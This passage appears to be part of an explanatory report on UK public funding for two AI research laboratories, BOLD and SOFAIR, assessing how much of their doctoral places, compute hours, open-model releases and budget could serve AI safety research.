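| Alternatives to backpropagation | BOLD | None of the three, unless greater stability prevents severe harm |
| AI that works with people | BOLD | Responsible AI; narrow AI safety if the research covers alignment |
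| Robots that learn from limited data | BOLD | Mainly capability; responsible AI where it covers safe use |

None of the aims is primarily about AI security. The published comments come mostly from the winners, their universities and their partners, so they are weak evidence of how alignment researchers elsewhere view the awards.

### What a safety researcher can obtain

Safety researchers can apply for jobs or PhD places at the two laboratories, but neither has announced grants for outside groups. UKRI set aside £2m for each laboratory to fund at least ten doctoral students. BOLD plans to start with 18 doctoral students and 12 fellows. At UKRI's minimum rates, the stipend and fees for a four-year PhD cost about £108,000, so £2m would barely cover 18 students without the companies' help. SOFAIR's students will be based at UCL and receive more than the minimum stipend.

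UKRI also raised its usual limit on international students from 30 to 50 per cent, which could help supervisors recruit alignment researchers from abroad. But the supervisors have to belong to one of the two laboratories, which include only five universities between them, with Oxford and UCL in both.

The original offer included 3 million GPU hours for the first 18 months, then up to 2 million a year. At the £2.50 an hour assumed earlier, 2 million hours would be worth £5m and would be enough to run the experiment on deceptive models about 95 times. Ministers did not say in June whether each laboratory would receive the full amount. As with other AIRR awards, the government can reschedule the work.

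The laboratories may help other research groups most through what they publish. BOLD has promised to release its models' parameters, training software and evaluation data, and SOFAIR is building an open-source frontier model to test its ideas. Safety researchers could study how these systems learned, as well as the finished models. But their existing tools might not work on unfamiliar architectures, and anyone who downloaded a model could try to remove its safeguards.

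The autumn assessment is the best opportunity to add safety research. UKRI expects the laboratories to bring in more partners and will look more closely at how they handle responsible research. It has not required either laboratory to spend a minimum share of its funding on safety.

### Funding record

- Announced: £1.6bn, including up to £60m for the two laboratories and probably £423m that ministers had announced before.
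- Traceable to universities: about £16m awarded initially, split between the consortia led by UCL and Oxford; up to £44m more depends on the assessment.
- Narrow AI safety: unknown; it is not the main aim of either laboratory.
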